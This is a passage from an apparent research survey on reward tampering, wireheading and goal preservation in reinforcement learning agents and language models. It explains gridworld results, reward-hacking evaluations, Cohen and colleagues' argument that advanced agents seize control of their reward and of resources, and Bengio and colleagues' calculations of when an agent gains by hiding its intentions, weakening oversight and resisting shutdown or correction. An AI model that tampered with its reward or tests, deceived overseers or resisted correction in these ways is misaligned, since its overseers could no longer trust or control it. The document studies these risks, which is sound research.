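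Africa and Ting prove that the optimal policy always manipulates, for any discount factor γ, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, some manipulative action has an expected reward of 1 in every state, and no honest action has an expected reward above r, where r is below 1. Manipulating at every step earns 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible return. An honest action followed by the best possible future earns at most r + γ/(1 − γ), which is lower by 1 − r. The result depends largely on the assumption that manipulation is free, certain to succeed and available in every state.

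A language model that grades its own answers comes close to meeting the conditions for reward-function influence. In Africa and Ting's experiment with two small models, when the self-assigned grade was the reward, grades on a summarising task exceeded the true scores by about 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the grade had no effect on the reward, the models were still overconfident, but the excess was smaller, at about 0.55.

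### Rewarding the whole history

Everitt and colleagues added input tampering to a version of the gridworld where the agent and its reward function receive a view of only the four tiles above and to the right of the agent. The reward is the number of diamonds in the latest view of the goal area. One tile adds a fake diamond to the view each time the agent visits it, like a small picture taped to the lens. Trying to add a fifth fake diamond clears them all. The agent gets the highest reward by filling the view with fake diamonds and then going to look at the goal area.

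A reward function based only on the latest image can't distinguish this from success, but one based on every action and observation so far can. If the agent's policy is deterministic, the history shows whether the agent has followed it, so the function can give reward only as long as it has. In this gridworld, such a function would reward an agent that steps up, steps right and then stops. Everitt and colleagues conclude that whenever some deterministic policy reliably performs the task, there is a history-based reward function that avoids input tampering.

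This result is of limited use, because a designer who can write down the right policy could program it directly. To help in practice, the reward function would have to distinguish success from failure in histories the designer did not foresee, which is difficult when the agent can influence how the world appears in them. The observations must also contain enough information about the task for a reliable policy to exist. Even then, history-based rewards do not prevent an agent from changing its reward function, because the original function cannot penalise the agent after another function has replaced it.

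### Rewarding what the agent believes

Hibbard's remedy is to calculate reward from the agent's model of the world instead of from its observations. The agent first learns this model from its actions and what follows them, and its utility function then depends on the state of the world according to the model. Hibbard compares this with caring about dogs that are out of sight in the kitchen. An owner who wants to know how the dogs are has a reason to avoid being deceived.

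In one of Hibbard's examples, an agent watches a switch that is either on or off. The switch keeps its position for four time steps and is then reset at random. The agent scores 1 whenever it correctly predicts the next position, and it can overwrite its own view of the switch. If it keeps watching, it is right on three steps out of four and guesses on the other, for an average of 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. If it overwrites its view, it loses track of the switch and averages 0.5. Fake observations don't help, because the agent knows they are fake and its utility depends on the switch in its model.

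The agent has a reason to keep observing because its environment is random. In a deterministic world, an agent that had learned an accurate model could predict everything without observing, so it would place no extra value on undistorted observations. Hibbard also acknowledges that his argument rests on examples and doesn't cover a broad class of agents.

A harder requirement is that the designer must define utility in terms of a model that doesn't exist yet. Hibbard proposes giving the agent descriptions, such as a person's name, address and photographs, and matching them to structures in the model after it has learned. If the match fails, the utility function refers to nothing. Everitt and colleagues give an example in which one predictive model represents 90% confidence in the first of two possible states as (0.9, 0.1), while another represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). If training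 replaces one model with the other, an unchanged reward function will encourage the opposite behaviour. An agent that foresees this may have a reason to keep its predictive model as it is.

Misinterpretation also makes gaming possible again, since an agent could seek out beliefs that the reward function misinterprets. The beliefs must also track progress on the task, which requires observations that sometimes reveal that progress. The gridworld meets this condition because the agent's view starts out clear and the agent can clear it again. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard answers the worry about accuracy by pointing out that agents with bad models will fail in much simpler ways, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. That is a fair point about accuracy, but it doesn't help with interpretation, because the reward function can be unable to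 interpret even an excellent model.

In the kernel task, a belief-based reward would depend on how long the agent thinks the computation takes. An agent that has moved the work to an untimed stream presumably still represents it as taking time. But someone would have to find that estimate inside a large neural network and read it correctly. A belief summarises the history and can't contain more information than the history does, so history-based rewards can express anything that belief-based rewards can. Everitt and colleagues leave the question of which is easier to design or train to experiment.

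### What authors call these failures

Researchers agree on most of the examples but on few of the names. The term "wireheading" comes from experiments in the 1950s in which rats pressed a button to stimulate the pleasure centres of their own brains and neglected to eat. Everitt and colleagues apply it to changes in the reward function's code or output. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses it for agents that subvert their evidence or reward, and treats agents that modify themselves as a separate problem. Hibbard treats the delusion box as a formal version of wireheading. Africa and Ting define wireheading as manipulation of the measurement process and classify it as a kind of reward hacking. Their definition covers both the kernel agents that hid work on another stream and those that replaced the timing functions, while the usage of Everitt and colleagues covers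 only the second group.

The meaning of "tampering" is no more settled. Everitt and colleagues say it excludes gaming, but later in the same paper they describe input tampering as a kind of gaming in which the agent gives the reward function false inputs.

Experimenters mostly use "reward hacking" as a blanket term that covers both exploiting a flawed reward function and changing it. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a coding benchmark, it covers both writing the expected test answers into a program and editing the test files. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, use it for a model that steps on and off a single reward tile instead of completing a lap, and for models that exploit what they observe in a tomato-watering task. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) puts specification gaming under the same heading as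 models that rewrite their own reward functions.

Authors also differ on whether the act or the outcome matters. Skalse and colleagues' definition of hacking requires a loss of true reward. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts any forbidden change to the tests as reward hacking, even if the model's answer is correct, but doesn't count merely reading them. This is closer to Everitt and colleagues' definition of tampering, which is based on the conditions that an agent breaks.

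METR calls any cheating "reward hacking", though it notes that the models receive no reward for their scores in its evaluations. It treats the cheating as evidence of what they learned in training, and it counted attempts to read answer files that didn't exist. Because the term is so broad, a rate of reward hacking can't be read as a rate of tampering. NVIDIA's 14.5% includes stored results as well as replaced timers, so it doesn't by itself show how often agents changed the code that scored them.

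## When does an optimal policy change the reward function?

A standard reinforcement learning agent picks the policy with the highest expected value of

R(S₁; Θ₁) + R(S₂; Θ₂) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₘ).

Each step's reward comes from the function in force at that step. The agent can therefore raise a later reward by reaching a better state or by changing the function beforehand so that it gives a higher reward. The setting the designer intended, Θ∗, doesn't appear in the sum of rewards, so the agent gains from any change to the function that raises the sum, whether the change corrects the function or corrupts it.

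How much reward an agent can get from a reward function depends on what the agent can do. A function that gives 100 for every diamond yields no reward if the agent can't reach any diamonds. Comparing two settings of Θ therefore requires finding the highest reward per step that the agent could sustain under each.

### The standard agent in the gridworld

For each of the four parameter settings in the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, the table shows the best the agent can do if it can deliver any of the objects, and what the designer gets as a result.

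| Parameter setting | Best objects to deliver | Observed reward per step | Intended reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial: diamond −1, rock +1 | Both rocks | +2 | −2 |
| Intended: diamond +1, rock −1 | The diamond | +1 | +1 |
| Both +1 | The diamond and both rocks | +3 | −1 |
| Both −1 | None | 0 | 0 |

Everitt and colleagues find that, given enough time, an optimal standard agent sets both parameters to +1 and then collects the rocks as well as the diamond. The rock parameter starts at +1, so the agent only needs to step once on the diamond tile if it keeps away from the user. If it visits the user, it has to step on the rock tile afterwards to undo half of the correction.

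The designer loses 1 per step with this agent, but would lose 2 per step with an agent that left the parameters alone and pushed both rocks into the goal area. Tampering happens to reduce the designer's loss here because it gives the agent a reason to deliver the diamond too.

### The break-even horizon

Changing the function usually takes time, and the agent may lose reward while it does so. Suppose the change takes k steps, during which the agent's rewards add up to −c. Afterwards it earns r′ per step, where it would have earned r per step without the change. Over a horizon of H steps, the totals are

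with the change: −c + (H − k) r′

without the change: H r

If r′ is greater than r, the change pays when

H > (c + k r′) / (r′ − r).

The term k r′ accounts for the higher reward the agent can't earn during the k steps it spends on the change. If r′ is no greater than r, the agent has no lasting gain to make up for what it loses by making the change.

In the gridworld, suppose that both rocks are already in the goal area and that the agent needs ten steps to flip the diamond parameter and fetch the diamond. The rocks earn 2 per step in the meantime, so c is −20, and the threshold is (−20 + 30) / (3 − 2) = 10 steps. The agent loses no reward during the detour, so it comes out ahead if even one step remains afterward. If the agent earned nothing during those ten steps, c would be 0 and the threshold would be 30. An agent can therefore lower the threshold by first doing the part of the task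 that already earns reward.

The attempt may also fail. If it succeeds with probability p, and a failure simply leaves the agent earning r as before, a single attempt pays when

H > k + (c + k r) / (p (r′ − r)).

If the chance of success is low, the agent needs a longer horizon to gain from tampering, but the incentive remains. But if people respond to a failed attempt by switching the agent off, so that it earns nothing afterwards, an attempt raises its expected return only if p r′ is greater than r, even over an unlimited horizon. An agent that earns 0.9 per step honestly, and could earn 1 by tampering, needs a success rate above 90%.

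An agent receives reward r per step if it keeps its reward function and r′ per step after changing it. The change takes one step, in which the agent receives −c. If the agent discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step and has no last step, changing the function gives a higher return than keeping it when γ > (r + c) / (r′ + c).

### Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist

When Θ stands for a person's state of mind, Carroll and colleagues call the standard objective real-time reward, because the person rates each moment as they see it at the time. They argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning implicitly maximise something close to this. The reward is usually engagement, such as clicks, and each click reflects the user's preferences when they click. To maximise long-run clicks, the system has to model, at least implicitly, how users' preferences change, and it can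 then also raise the total by changing those preferences.

In Carroll and colleagues' example, Bob rates conspiracy theories at −100 until he has seen some and at 100 afterwards. The system therefore gets a reward of −100 for the first exposure and 100 for each later one, while leaving Bob alone gives 10 per step. With k = 1, c = 100, r = 10 and r′ = 100, the break-even horizon is 200/90, or about 2.2 steps. Over two steps, showing Bob conspiracy theories gives a total reward of 0 and leaving him alone gives 20. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30. This agrees with their statement that the optimal policy influences Bob for any horizon above 2. A discounting agent would also influence him for any γ above 0.55.

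Once Bob has changed, the agent has no reason to stop, because Bob now rates doing nothing at −100 and stopping would earn the agent 200 less reward on that step than carrying on. The rule applies at every step, with H as the number of steps remaining. If something returned Bob to his original view with only two steps left, an optimal agent would not influence him again.

The result depends on adding ratings that Bob gives in two different states of mind. Suppose that Bob the conspiracy theorist rated every option 95 lower: −195 for doing nothing and 5 for more theories. He would still prefer the theories by the same margin, but the agent would get only 5 per step by converting him, compared with 10 for leaving him alone, so it would never be optimal to convert him. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the optimal policy in an ordinary MDP with a fixed horizon, but here a constant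 added to the ratings Bob gives as a conspiracy theorist determines whether the agent influences him. This constant can't be inferred from people's choices between equally long stretches of behaviour, because it cancels out of every comparison.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that comparing ratings across a person's different selves is contested. They consider the reply that if Bob objected to being converted, he would rate the first exposure low enough to outweigh all the reward the agent could earn later. But the converted Bob could respond by raising his own ratings, and the two selves would keep making their ratings more extreme indefinitely. The calculation therefore shows what an agent maximising real-time reward would do given certain ratings, but does not establish that those ratings measure what is good for Bob.

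### A theorem for long horizons

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for what they call 2-reward models, in which the world is deterministic and there are two reward parameters, θ₀ and θ₁. The person starts with θ₀. The parameter changes to θ₁ only if the agent takes a particular influence action in a particular reachable state, and it can never change back.

Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the long-run average of real-time reward per step when the agent follows policy π from state s and parameter θ. Let s₀ be the initial state and s′ the state that follows the influence action. The theorem states that if some policy π satisfies

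r̄(π, s′, θ₁) − max r̄(π₀, s₀, θ₀) > ε,

where the maximum is over all policies π₀ that never bring about θ₁, then real-time reward creates an incentive for influence at every sufficiently long horizon.

A proof uses the same idea as the break-even rule. In a finite, deterministic model, the agent can reach the influence action in a fixed number of steps, losing at most a fixed amount of reward. An agent that never influences the person can collect more than its long-run average for a while, but the total excess is bounded. After the change, the influencing agent gains on it by more than ε per step on average. Over a long enough horizon, these gains exceed the initial loss and the other agent's bounded excess, so no policy that avoids θ₁ can be optimal.

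The theorem doesn't cover Bob's case, because he returns to his original view if the system stops. An agent can still have an incentive to make a reversible change, but it has to account for any reward it loses by maintaining that change. With Bob it loses none, since the same action that keeps him converted also earns 100. If he instead reverts with probability q after each step as a conspiracy theorist, whatever the agent shows him, and the agent loses 100 each time it converts him, its long-run average reward is 100 (1 − q) / (1 + q) per step. This exceeds 10 as long as q is below about 0.82.

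The assumption of determinism also excludes attempts that may fail and people whose preferences drift by themselves. Influence is defined by comparison with what would happen if the agent did nothing, so if Bob were going to become a conspiracy theorist anyway, an optimal policy might end with a converted Bob without having influenced him. With three or more reward functions, a move to one with higher rewards may also make a later move to a much worse one unavoidable, so comparing the averages under the first two is no longer enough to determine whether an optimal policy changes the reward function.

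The theorem gives only a sufficient condition. Even if the two long-run averages are equal, an agent may still influence the person because the influence action earns a one-off bonus, and some influence, such as clickbait, increases reward only over short horizons. The theorem also doesn't specify how long the horizon must be, which depends on the rewards gained and lost in the particular case.

### When a change doesn't pay

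An agent has nothing to gain by changing its reward function if it can already earn the maximum reward at every step by doing the task, because r is then as high as r′ could be. This holds even if the function gives less than the maximum in some other states. If the task earns slightly less than the maximum, the incentive remains, but the break-even horizon is longer. For example, if the agent earns 0.99 per step by doing the task and 1 per step after tampering, and the change takes one step and carries a penalty of 5, the break-even horizon is 6/0.01, or 600 steps.

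An agent also has no reason to change its reward function if every other setting it can reach would give it less reward. If the gridworld had a rock tile but no diamond tile and no user, stepping on the rock tile would set both parameters to −1 and reduce the agent's best reward from 2 per step to 0, so the agent would avoid the tile.

Finally, the change can lose the agent more reward than it gains. Metoyer (2026) worked out such a case for input tampering in *Satisfied, Not Solving*. The agent has to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. It also has three needs, for exploring, grasping and opening, which grow over time. D measures how unmet these needs are, and at each step the agent receives the fall in D, Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁, in addition to its task reward. One action resets all the needs to zero without any progress on the task. Over an episode, the intermediate values of D cancel, so the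 rewards for these falls add up to D at the start minus D at the end. No policy can therefore earn more than the starting value, 0.75, from its needs in an episode.

Resetting the needs again immediately gains nothing, because they have to grow back first. On a small, simplified version of the grid, Metoyer found that the optimal policy resets them once if they grow slowly and twice if they grow four times as fast, and that it still reaches the goal. Tampering adds only 0.012 to the total in the slow case and 0.048 in the fast one. The optimal policy stops tampering if the penalty per reset is just over 0.011 in the slow case or 0.035 in the fast one. These figures are for the optimal policy, which Metoyer's trained agents mostly failed to reach.

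Models in which manipulation replaces the task altogether, such as Africa and Ting's, assume that the gain from manipulation lasts. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), one rewiring action fixes every later reward above any the agent could earn legitimately. It follows almost immediately that an optimal agent rewires itself. It is harder to determine whether a real agent would ever have such an action and know that it had it.

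### An agent that has to find out where its reward comes from

In the gridworld, the agent knows what the parameter tiles do. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) consider an agent that has to learn what its reward depends on. They argue that such an agent can never tell whether its reward depends on the message it receives or on what the message is about.

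The main example is a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera films the display, a program reads the number from the picture, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The number on the box is always correct, so the example excludes the problem of a badly chosen reward.

The agent's experience so far fits two models of the world. Reward equals the number on the box in what Cohen and colleagues call the distal model, and the number the camera records in the proximal model. The agent could test them by putting a sheet of paper with a different number on it in front of the camera. Its reward would then be the number on the paper, which would refute the distal model, and from then on the agent would try to control what the camera records. Covering the display is input tampering, but rewriting the program that reads the camera's picture could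 count as changing the reward function. The argument applies to any link between the box and the agent.

Cohen goes through the six assumptions behind the argument in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. The first is that a sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people do. He reasons that an agent facing one unfamiliar video game after another can do well only if it quickly works out what each game rewards. Cohen accepts that training can produce a policy that does a narrow task without such reasoning, but argues that many economically valuable tasks require an agent to work out what it should be doing as it goes along.

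He then assumes that the agent plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information. Suppose it gives the proximal model probability p, would gain g per step if that model were true and it acted on it, and has H steps left. A test that costs c is worth making roughly when

p g H > c.

In Cohen's example of a test that isn't worth making, the agent thinks the other hypothesis is a billion times more likely, and only the next five rewards matter. With rewards between 0 and 1, it could expect to gain at most about five billionths from the test. Cohen doesn't think every advanced agent has to plan this way, and he has designed one that doesn't. But he claims that ordinary progress in reinforcement learning will probably lead to agents that do.

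The next assumption is that p isn't tiny, meaning that the agent has no overwhelming initial bias towards the distal model. Cohen says this assumption would fail for a chess program. The hypothesis that the program gets reward for winning is far simpler than the hypothesis that it is on a planet where a computer evaluates its games. An agent that works in the wider world already has to understand cameras and computers, so it needs little more to represent the proximal model.

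One of the interviewers suggests teaching the agent the difference by covering the camera a few times during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replies that the designers would have to send this message through some signal, such as a button. The agent could then adopt the model that reward equals what the camera sees unless someone presses the button, which would also fit all the new data. He adds that more training of this kind might make the proximal model so complicated that the agent ignores it, and he would like people to investigate this. The argument includes no estimate of how strongly a real system would favour either model, though its conclusion depends heavily on this.

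The agent must also lose little reward by testing, so that c is small. Cohen thinks a clever agent with many possible actions can usually find an experiment like this. A chess program couldn't easily find one, because it can only move pieces. The assumption can also fail for an agent that maximizes only its next few rewards, since an experiment takes up much of that period.

Under these four assumptions, the agent has an incentive to control what its camera sees. The last two assumptions are that an agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably find some way to take power over its surroundings, and that it would beat less capable opponents, including people, in any contest it is possible to win.

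Cohen argues that an agent would seek a lot of power just to hold up a piece of paper, because it can always make its reward a little more secure. If it can raise the probability of receiving the maximum for a million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷, it will do so, because its objective doesn't penalize using resources. In *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter write that the agent could always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays or people, so it would compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth.

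The interviewers object that taking over the world is very hard, and that powerful groups have tried and failed. Cohen agrees that it is hard, and he doubts that the argument works for only moderately advanced agents. People would switch off an agent that did anything alarming before it had the power to stop them, so tampering would be a poor way for it to earn reward. The argument therefore doesn't predict small attempts at tampering that gradually become more serious. A pure long-term maximiser that expected people to notice would behave well until it expected to win.

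Another objection is that people could use other advanced systems to guard against such an agent. Cohen replies that the guards would also have an incentive to secure their own rewards, so they would have no reason to refuse if the agent offered to do this for them. This reply works only if the guards maximise reward and meet the earlier assumptions themselves, since it gives no reason to expect other kinds of systems to accept the offer.

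The whole argument also assumes that the agent pursues reward in the first place, which a system trained with reward need not do.

### Protecting the change

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, consider what an agent has to do besides tampering. They compare the agent to a bear that a trainer has taught to do tricks for fish. Once the bear is fully grown and understands its own strength, it can take the fish from the trainer's hand and no longer needs the tricks. Similarly, an agent that understands its own training might conclude that all its past successes led to a high value in some memory location. If it could write to that location, it could receive the maximum reward at every step, whether or not it satisfied a request.

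But the operators might notice and switch the computer off. Bengio and colleagues argue that the optimal policy therefore also prevents people from ending the tampering and secures the electricity and spare parts the computer needs.

A simple calculation supports them. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 0.5 per step by working honestly and 1 per step by tampering, and has 10,000 steps ahead of it. If it tampers openly, there is a 1% chance after each step that people notice and switch it off. It then earns about 100 on average before it is shut down, while honest work would earn 5,000. Tampering beats honest work only if the agent can reduce the chance of a shutdown to less than about 1 in 6,300 per step. Over a horizon of only 100 steps, the agent would not need to reduce that chance, since open tampering would earn about 63 and honest work 50.

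An agent may also do better by waiting to tamper. Suppose it has one chance to permanently change its reward function, and people will switch it off for good if it fails. An attempt now succeeds with probability 0.6, and an attempt after 100 more steps of honest work succeeds with probability 0.9. Over 10,000 steps, the agent can expect a total reward of 6,000 if it tries now, 8,960 if it waits and 5,000 if it never tries. Bengio and colleagues conclude that the mere possibility of tampering later gives an agent reason to preserve itself, gather power and hide its intentions now. In the meantime, it might pursue reward mainly to avoid suspicion.

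With the same numbers and a 1% chance of detection per step, the agent with 10,000 steps ahead of it does much better by working honestly, as long as it can't weaken the oversight. If it can, the reward it could gain by tampering also gives it a reason to weaken the oversight.

Bengio and colleagues describe the assumptions that make tampering optimal as mild, citing the 2022 paper. Cohen, an author of both papers, was more guarded in the interview. He thought the outcome likely in practice, but said that the agent isn't guaranteed to plan rationally and that its openness to the proximal model depends on the setting. An agent designed to break either assumption might have no reason to tamper, and so no tampering to protect.

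## Why does an agent that judges the future by its present reward function protect that function?

A standard agent can gain by changing its reward function because it scores each future state by whichever function will be in force at that time. Current-reward optimisation removes this gain. The agent scores every future state by the function in force when it makes its choice, even if it expects a different one to be in force later. For a choice at time k, the objective changes from

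R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ₊₁) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ₊₂) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₘ)

to

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₖ).

Θₖ is already set when the agent acts, so no action can change the function used to score the future. In the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, the initial function gives +1 per step for all three objects together and +2 per step for the two rocks alone, so the agent gains nothing from the diamond tile.

An agent that judges the future by its present reward function, Θₖ, may still have a reason to influence its later reward functions. At time k + 1, it will choose its action using Θₖ₊₁. If this differs from Θₖ, the action may score badly under Θₖ. An agent that foresees this does best by keeping its reward function unchanged.

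### The Gödel machine

The idea goes back at least to *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003). A Gödel machine is a program that can rewrite any of its own code, including the part that decides on rewrites. It starts with axioms that describe its hardware, initial code, environment and utility function, which is typically the expected total reward over the rest of its lifetime. One part of the program interacts with the environment while another searches for a proof that making a particular rewrite now yields higher utility than leaving the code alone. Once it finds such a proof, the machine makes the rewrite. The utility of leaving the code alone accounts for the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so the proof also shows that making the rewrite now is better than waiting.

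The machine can rewrite its utility function too, but only after proving that the new function is better by the standard of the old one. It must therefore forgo every improvement it can't prove. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

If utility is the sum of reward signals that the machine receives as inputs, the test also doesn't stop the machine from taking control of whatever sends those signals, because doing so leaves the definition of utility unchanged. Schmidhuber mentions environments where the best course is to repeat one pleasure-giving action forever, as fast as possible, and where the machine may delete most of its own software, including the proof searcher. An agent whose present goal is to receive a high number has no reason to preserve the program that produces the number, so current-reward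 optimisation prevents tampering only if the agent itself applies its reward function to the states it predicts.

### Goal preservation

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, argued that almost any sufficiently powerful AI system would protect its utility function. If a book-loving agent were given the goal of burning books by a malicious agent, it would spend the rest of its existence working against what it values now, so it has a strong reason to prevent the change.

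Omohundro's other example is a chess-playing robot with an internal register that counts the games it has won. The robot can increase this number without playing, which raises its utility if its utility is the number in the register, but not if it is the number of games the robot actually wins. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a robot with the second utility function also opposes its designers' attempt to add checkers to that function, because it would then play less chess.

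*A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a philosophy paper, disputes the argument on the grounds that an agent that abandons a goal no longer needs the means to it, and so doesn't fail by not taking them. If this is right, rationality alone doesn't require agents to preserve their goals. The formal models avoid the problem by stipulating that an agent with the current-reward objective compares whole futures at time k, including the steps that follow any change, and values all of them by Θₖ. A future in which the agent stops pursuing its present goal usually scores lower. Whether a given system makes this comparison depends on how it works, which can't be determined from the mathematics.

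### Hibbard's Proposition 4

Hibbard proposed basing reward on the agent's model of the world. He wanted to know whether an agent with such a utility function might replace it with one that made self-delusion attractive, and he gave a proof on this question in the same paper.

In his model, a policy π takes the history so far, h, and returns both an action a and the policy π′ that the agent will use next. Leaving out the average over possible observations, its value is

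v(π, h) = u(h) + γ v(π′, ha).

The agent's policy, π∗, always picks the action and successor with the highest value. By Proposition 4, π∗ always picks itself as successor if the discount factor is constant, the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program, and the agent changes policy only for a strict improvement.

Suppose, for contradiction, that π∗ switches to another policy π′. The switch must be a strict improvement, so after at least one observation π′ would do better than π∗ from the next step onwards. But at that step π∗ would choose the best of all available pairs of action and successor, including the pair π′ would choose, so π′ can't do better.

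Without a constant discount factor, today's agent and tomorrow's could disagree about the same trade-off, and today's could gain by replacing tomorrow's. If other agents could read its program, the agent might benefit from changing it because of how they would respond. The agent can still learn under the proposition. Hibbard points out that it improves its predictions by looking back at its history, which is already part of the model, so it doesn't need to modify itself to do so.

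### Hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents

Hibbard's Proposition 4 shows that an optimal policy can leave itself unchanged. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, wanted to guarantee that every optimal policy is safe, however it breaks ties. They also observe that Hibbard's statement holds even for an agent that doesn't understand self-modification, since such an agent never sees a strict reason to change itself.

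In their model, with each action the agent does something in the world and chooses the utility function it will have next. It can choose any function at any time, without penalty. The utility at each step is between 0 and 1.

One example is an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface, which returns a description of the board and a reward. A bug in the interface lets the agent type a command that makes its utility function return 1 whatever happens. Whether the agent uses the command depends on how it values the future.

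A hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function that it will have by then. If hₜ is the history up to step t and uₜ₊₁ is the function the agent selects at step t, it maximises the expected value of

uₜ₊₁(hₜ) + γ uₜ₊₂(hₜ₊₁) + γ² uₜ₊₃(hₜ₊₂) + …

Always selecting the constant function is then optimal, because every term equals 1 and the total is 1/(1 − γ), which no policy can exceed. The chess agent types the command, after which all moves are equally good. Everitt, Filan and colleagues worry most about such an agent protecting its own survival to keep collecting utility, but they allow that it might instead not care about being shut down.

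The other two agents judge all future steps by the present function, uₜ:

uₜ(hₜ) + γ uₜ(hₜ₊₁) + γ² uₜ(hₜ₊₂) + …

An ignorant agent predicts that its present policy will choose all its later actions, whatever modifications it makes. It therefore predicts the same future for two plans that differ only in a modification, and values them equally. The chess agent values a move the same with or without the command, so it may disable itself by accident.

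A realistic agent predicts that later versions of itself will act on whatever reward function they have. It expects that it would stop trying to win after the command, which scores badly by its present function, so it doesn't use the command. According to the theorem, if the initial policy is optimal for a realistic agent, then every policy it later changes into also acts optimally by the original function u₁.

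The proof is by induction on time steps. Suppose the policy at step t is optimal by u₁, and some possible successor would act suboptimally after a particular observation. The model gives every observation a probability above zero, so that successor is worth strictly less than the original policy, and an optimal policy never selects it. The policy at step t + 1 is therefore also optimal by u₁, and the same reasoning applies to step t + 2 and onward. The agent can still choose a successor that ties with the original, such as a version of itself that runs faster, because any successor that ties must act equally well.

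| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects later actions to follow | Changing the utility function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Later functions | Either the present or the later policy | Seeks it |
| Ignorant | The present function | The present policy | Is indifferent |
| Realistic | The present function | The later policy | Avoids any change that would worsen its later actions |

The guarantee covers only situations that the agent reaches. It also does not rule out input tampering. Everitt, Filan and colleagues note that a realistic chess agent might still alter the chessboard program so that it outputs a high reward without a win.

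### Agents that make mistakes

One might expect an agent that is nearly optimal to be nearly safe. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, show that this need not be so. They consider a realistic agent whose choices may fall short of the best available value by up to ε. After t steps in which it could modify itself, it may have lost as much as

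min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ))

of the value still available to it by its original goals. No smaller bound holds in general, apart from a constant factor.

Discounting makes the possible loss grow over time. A loss at step t counts today for only γᵗ⁻¹ of its size, so a modification that loses ε/γᵗ⁻¹ at step t counts as a loss of ε now, which is within the agent's margin of error. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.95, the possible loss is about 0.12 at step 50 and 1.6 at step 100. By step 150 it reaches 20, which is all the agent could have earned.

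Mistaken knowledge doesn't compound in this way. If the agent optimises perfectly but its utility function is off by up to 0.01 per step, it loses at most 2 × 0.01/(1 − 0.95) = 0.4, however long it runs. Being able to modify itself doesn't raise this limit, because the agent protects its slightly wrong function as reliably as it would protect the right one.

These are worst cases. Tětek and colleagues don't expect every imperfect agent to do this badly, and their model assumes that the agent has unlimited power over its own code and that nobody can correct it. But no real system optimises perfectly, so their result means that the theorem can't reassure us about realistic agents.

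### What the protection depends on

In their later work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues call the realistic agent TI-considering, where TI stands for time-inconsistency. A current-reward agent whose reward function changes may undo its own earlier work, for instance by pushing rocks into the goal area and later clearing them out to make room for diamonds. A TI-considering agent takes this possibility into account when it plans.

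Everitt and colleagues draw the causal influence diagram as if a different agent made each decision, with each agent maximizing the reward function in force at its step. The first decision can affect the first agent's reward through the path A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃. Θ₂, the reward function at step 2, matters to the first agent only because it determines the action A₂. The first agent should therefore use this influence to make sure that A₂ is the best action according to Θ₁. Θ₂ doesn't have to be identical to Θ₁ for that, since doubling all the rewards, for example, would leave every choice the same.

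The diagram must lack certain other arrows for this to be the agent's only reason to influence Θ. Everitt and colleagues rule out those arrows with three assumptions.

The argument that an agent will protect its reward function assumes that the function is private, meaning that it can't directly affect the state of the world. This assumption fails if others can inspect the function. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with the example of an agent that adds to its utility function a preference for retaliating even at a loss to itself, then reveals the change. The change serves the agent's original goals because its threats now deter attackers. A system may also have a reason to adopt a new goal in a trade. *Rational agents have universal drives* gives the example of a system that has become very poor and might take a marketer's money to start promoting the marketer's products. An agent short of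 memory might also delete parts of its function that it expects never to need.

For the agent to protect its reward function, the function must also be uninformative about how the world works. Suppose a delivery robot doesn't know which of two roads is flooded, but its user does. The robot could alter its reward function to penalise the northern road and watch how the user responds. If the user quickly restores the function, the northern road is probably passable. The robot can therefore have a reason to change its function to get information, even if it has no reason to act on the new one.

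Finally, rewards must be state-based, meaning that the reward for a state can't depend on which reward function is in force when the state occurs. Omohundro describes a utility function that breaks this rule because it measures how long the utility function stored inside the agent is zero. An agent maximises it by replacing the stored function with zero. Omohundro thinks nobody is likely to want such a system, but less contrived goals can have the same form. For example, an assistant that values having whatever goals its owner approves of has a reason to change its goals when the owner starts to approve of different ones.

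Everitt and colleagues accept that many real settings will violate these assumptions to some extent, so a designer has to judge case by case how much the violation matters.

### Resisting correction

The gridworld meets all three assumptions, and its reward function starts out wrong. The table shows what a TI-considering agent expects from each parameter setting, assuming its later versions will act on that setting and can deliver any of the objects.

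| What the agent does to its function | What it later delivers | Value per step by the initial function | Intended reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves it alone | Both rocks | +2 | −2 |
| Visits the user | The diamond | −1 | +1 |
| Sets both parameters to +1 | The diamond and both rocks | +1 | −1 |
| Sets both parameters to −1 | Nothing | 0 | 0 |

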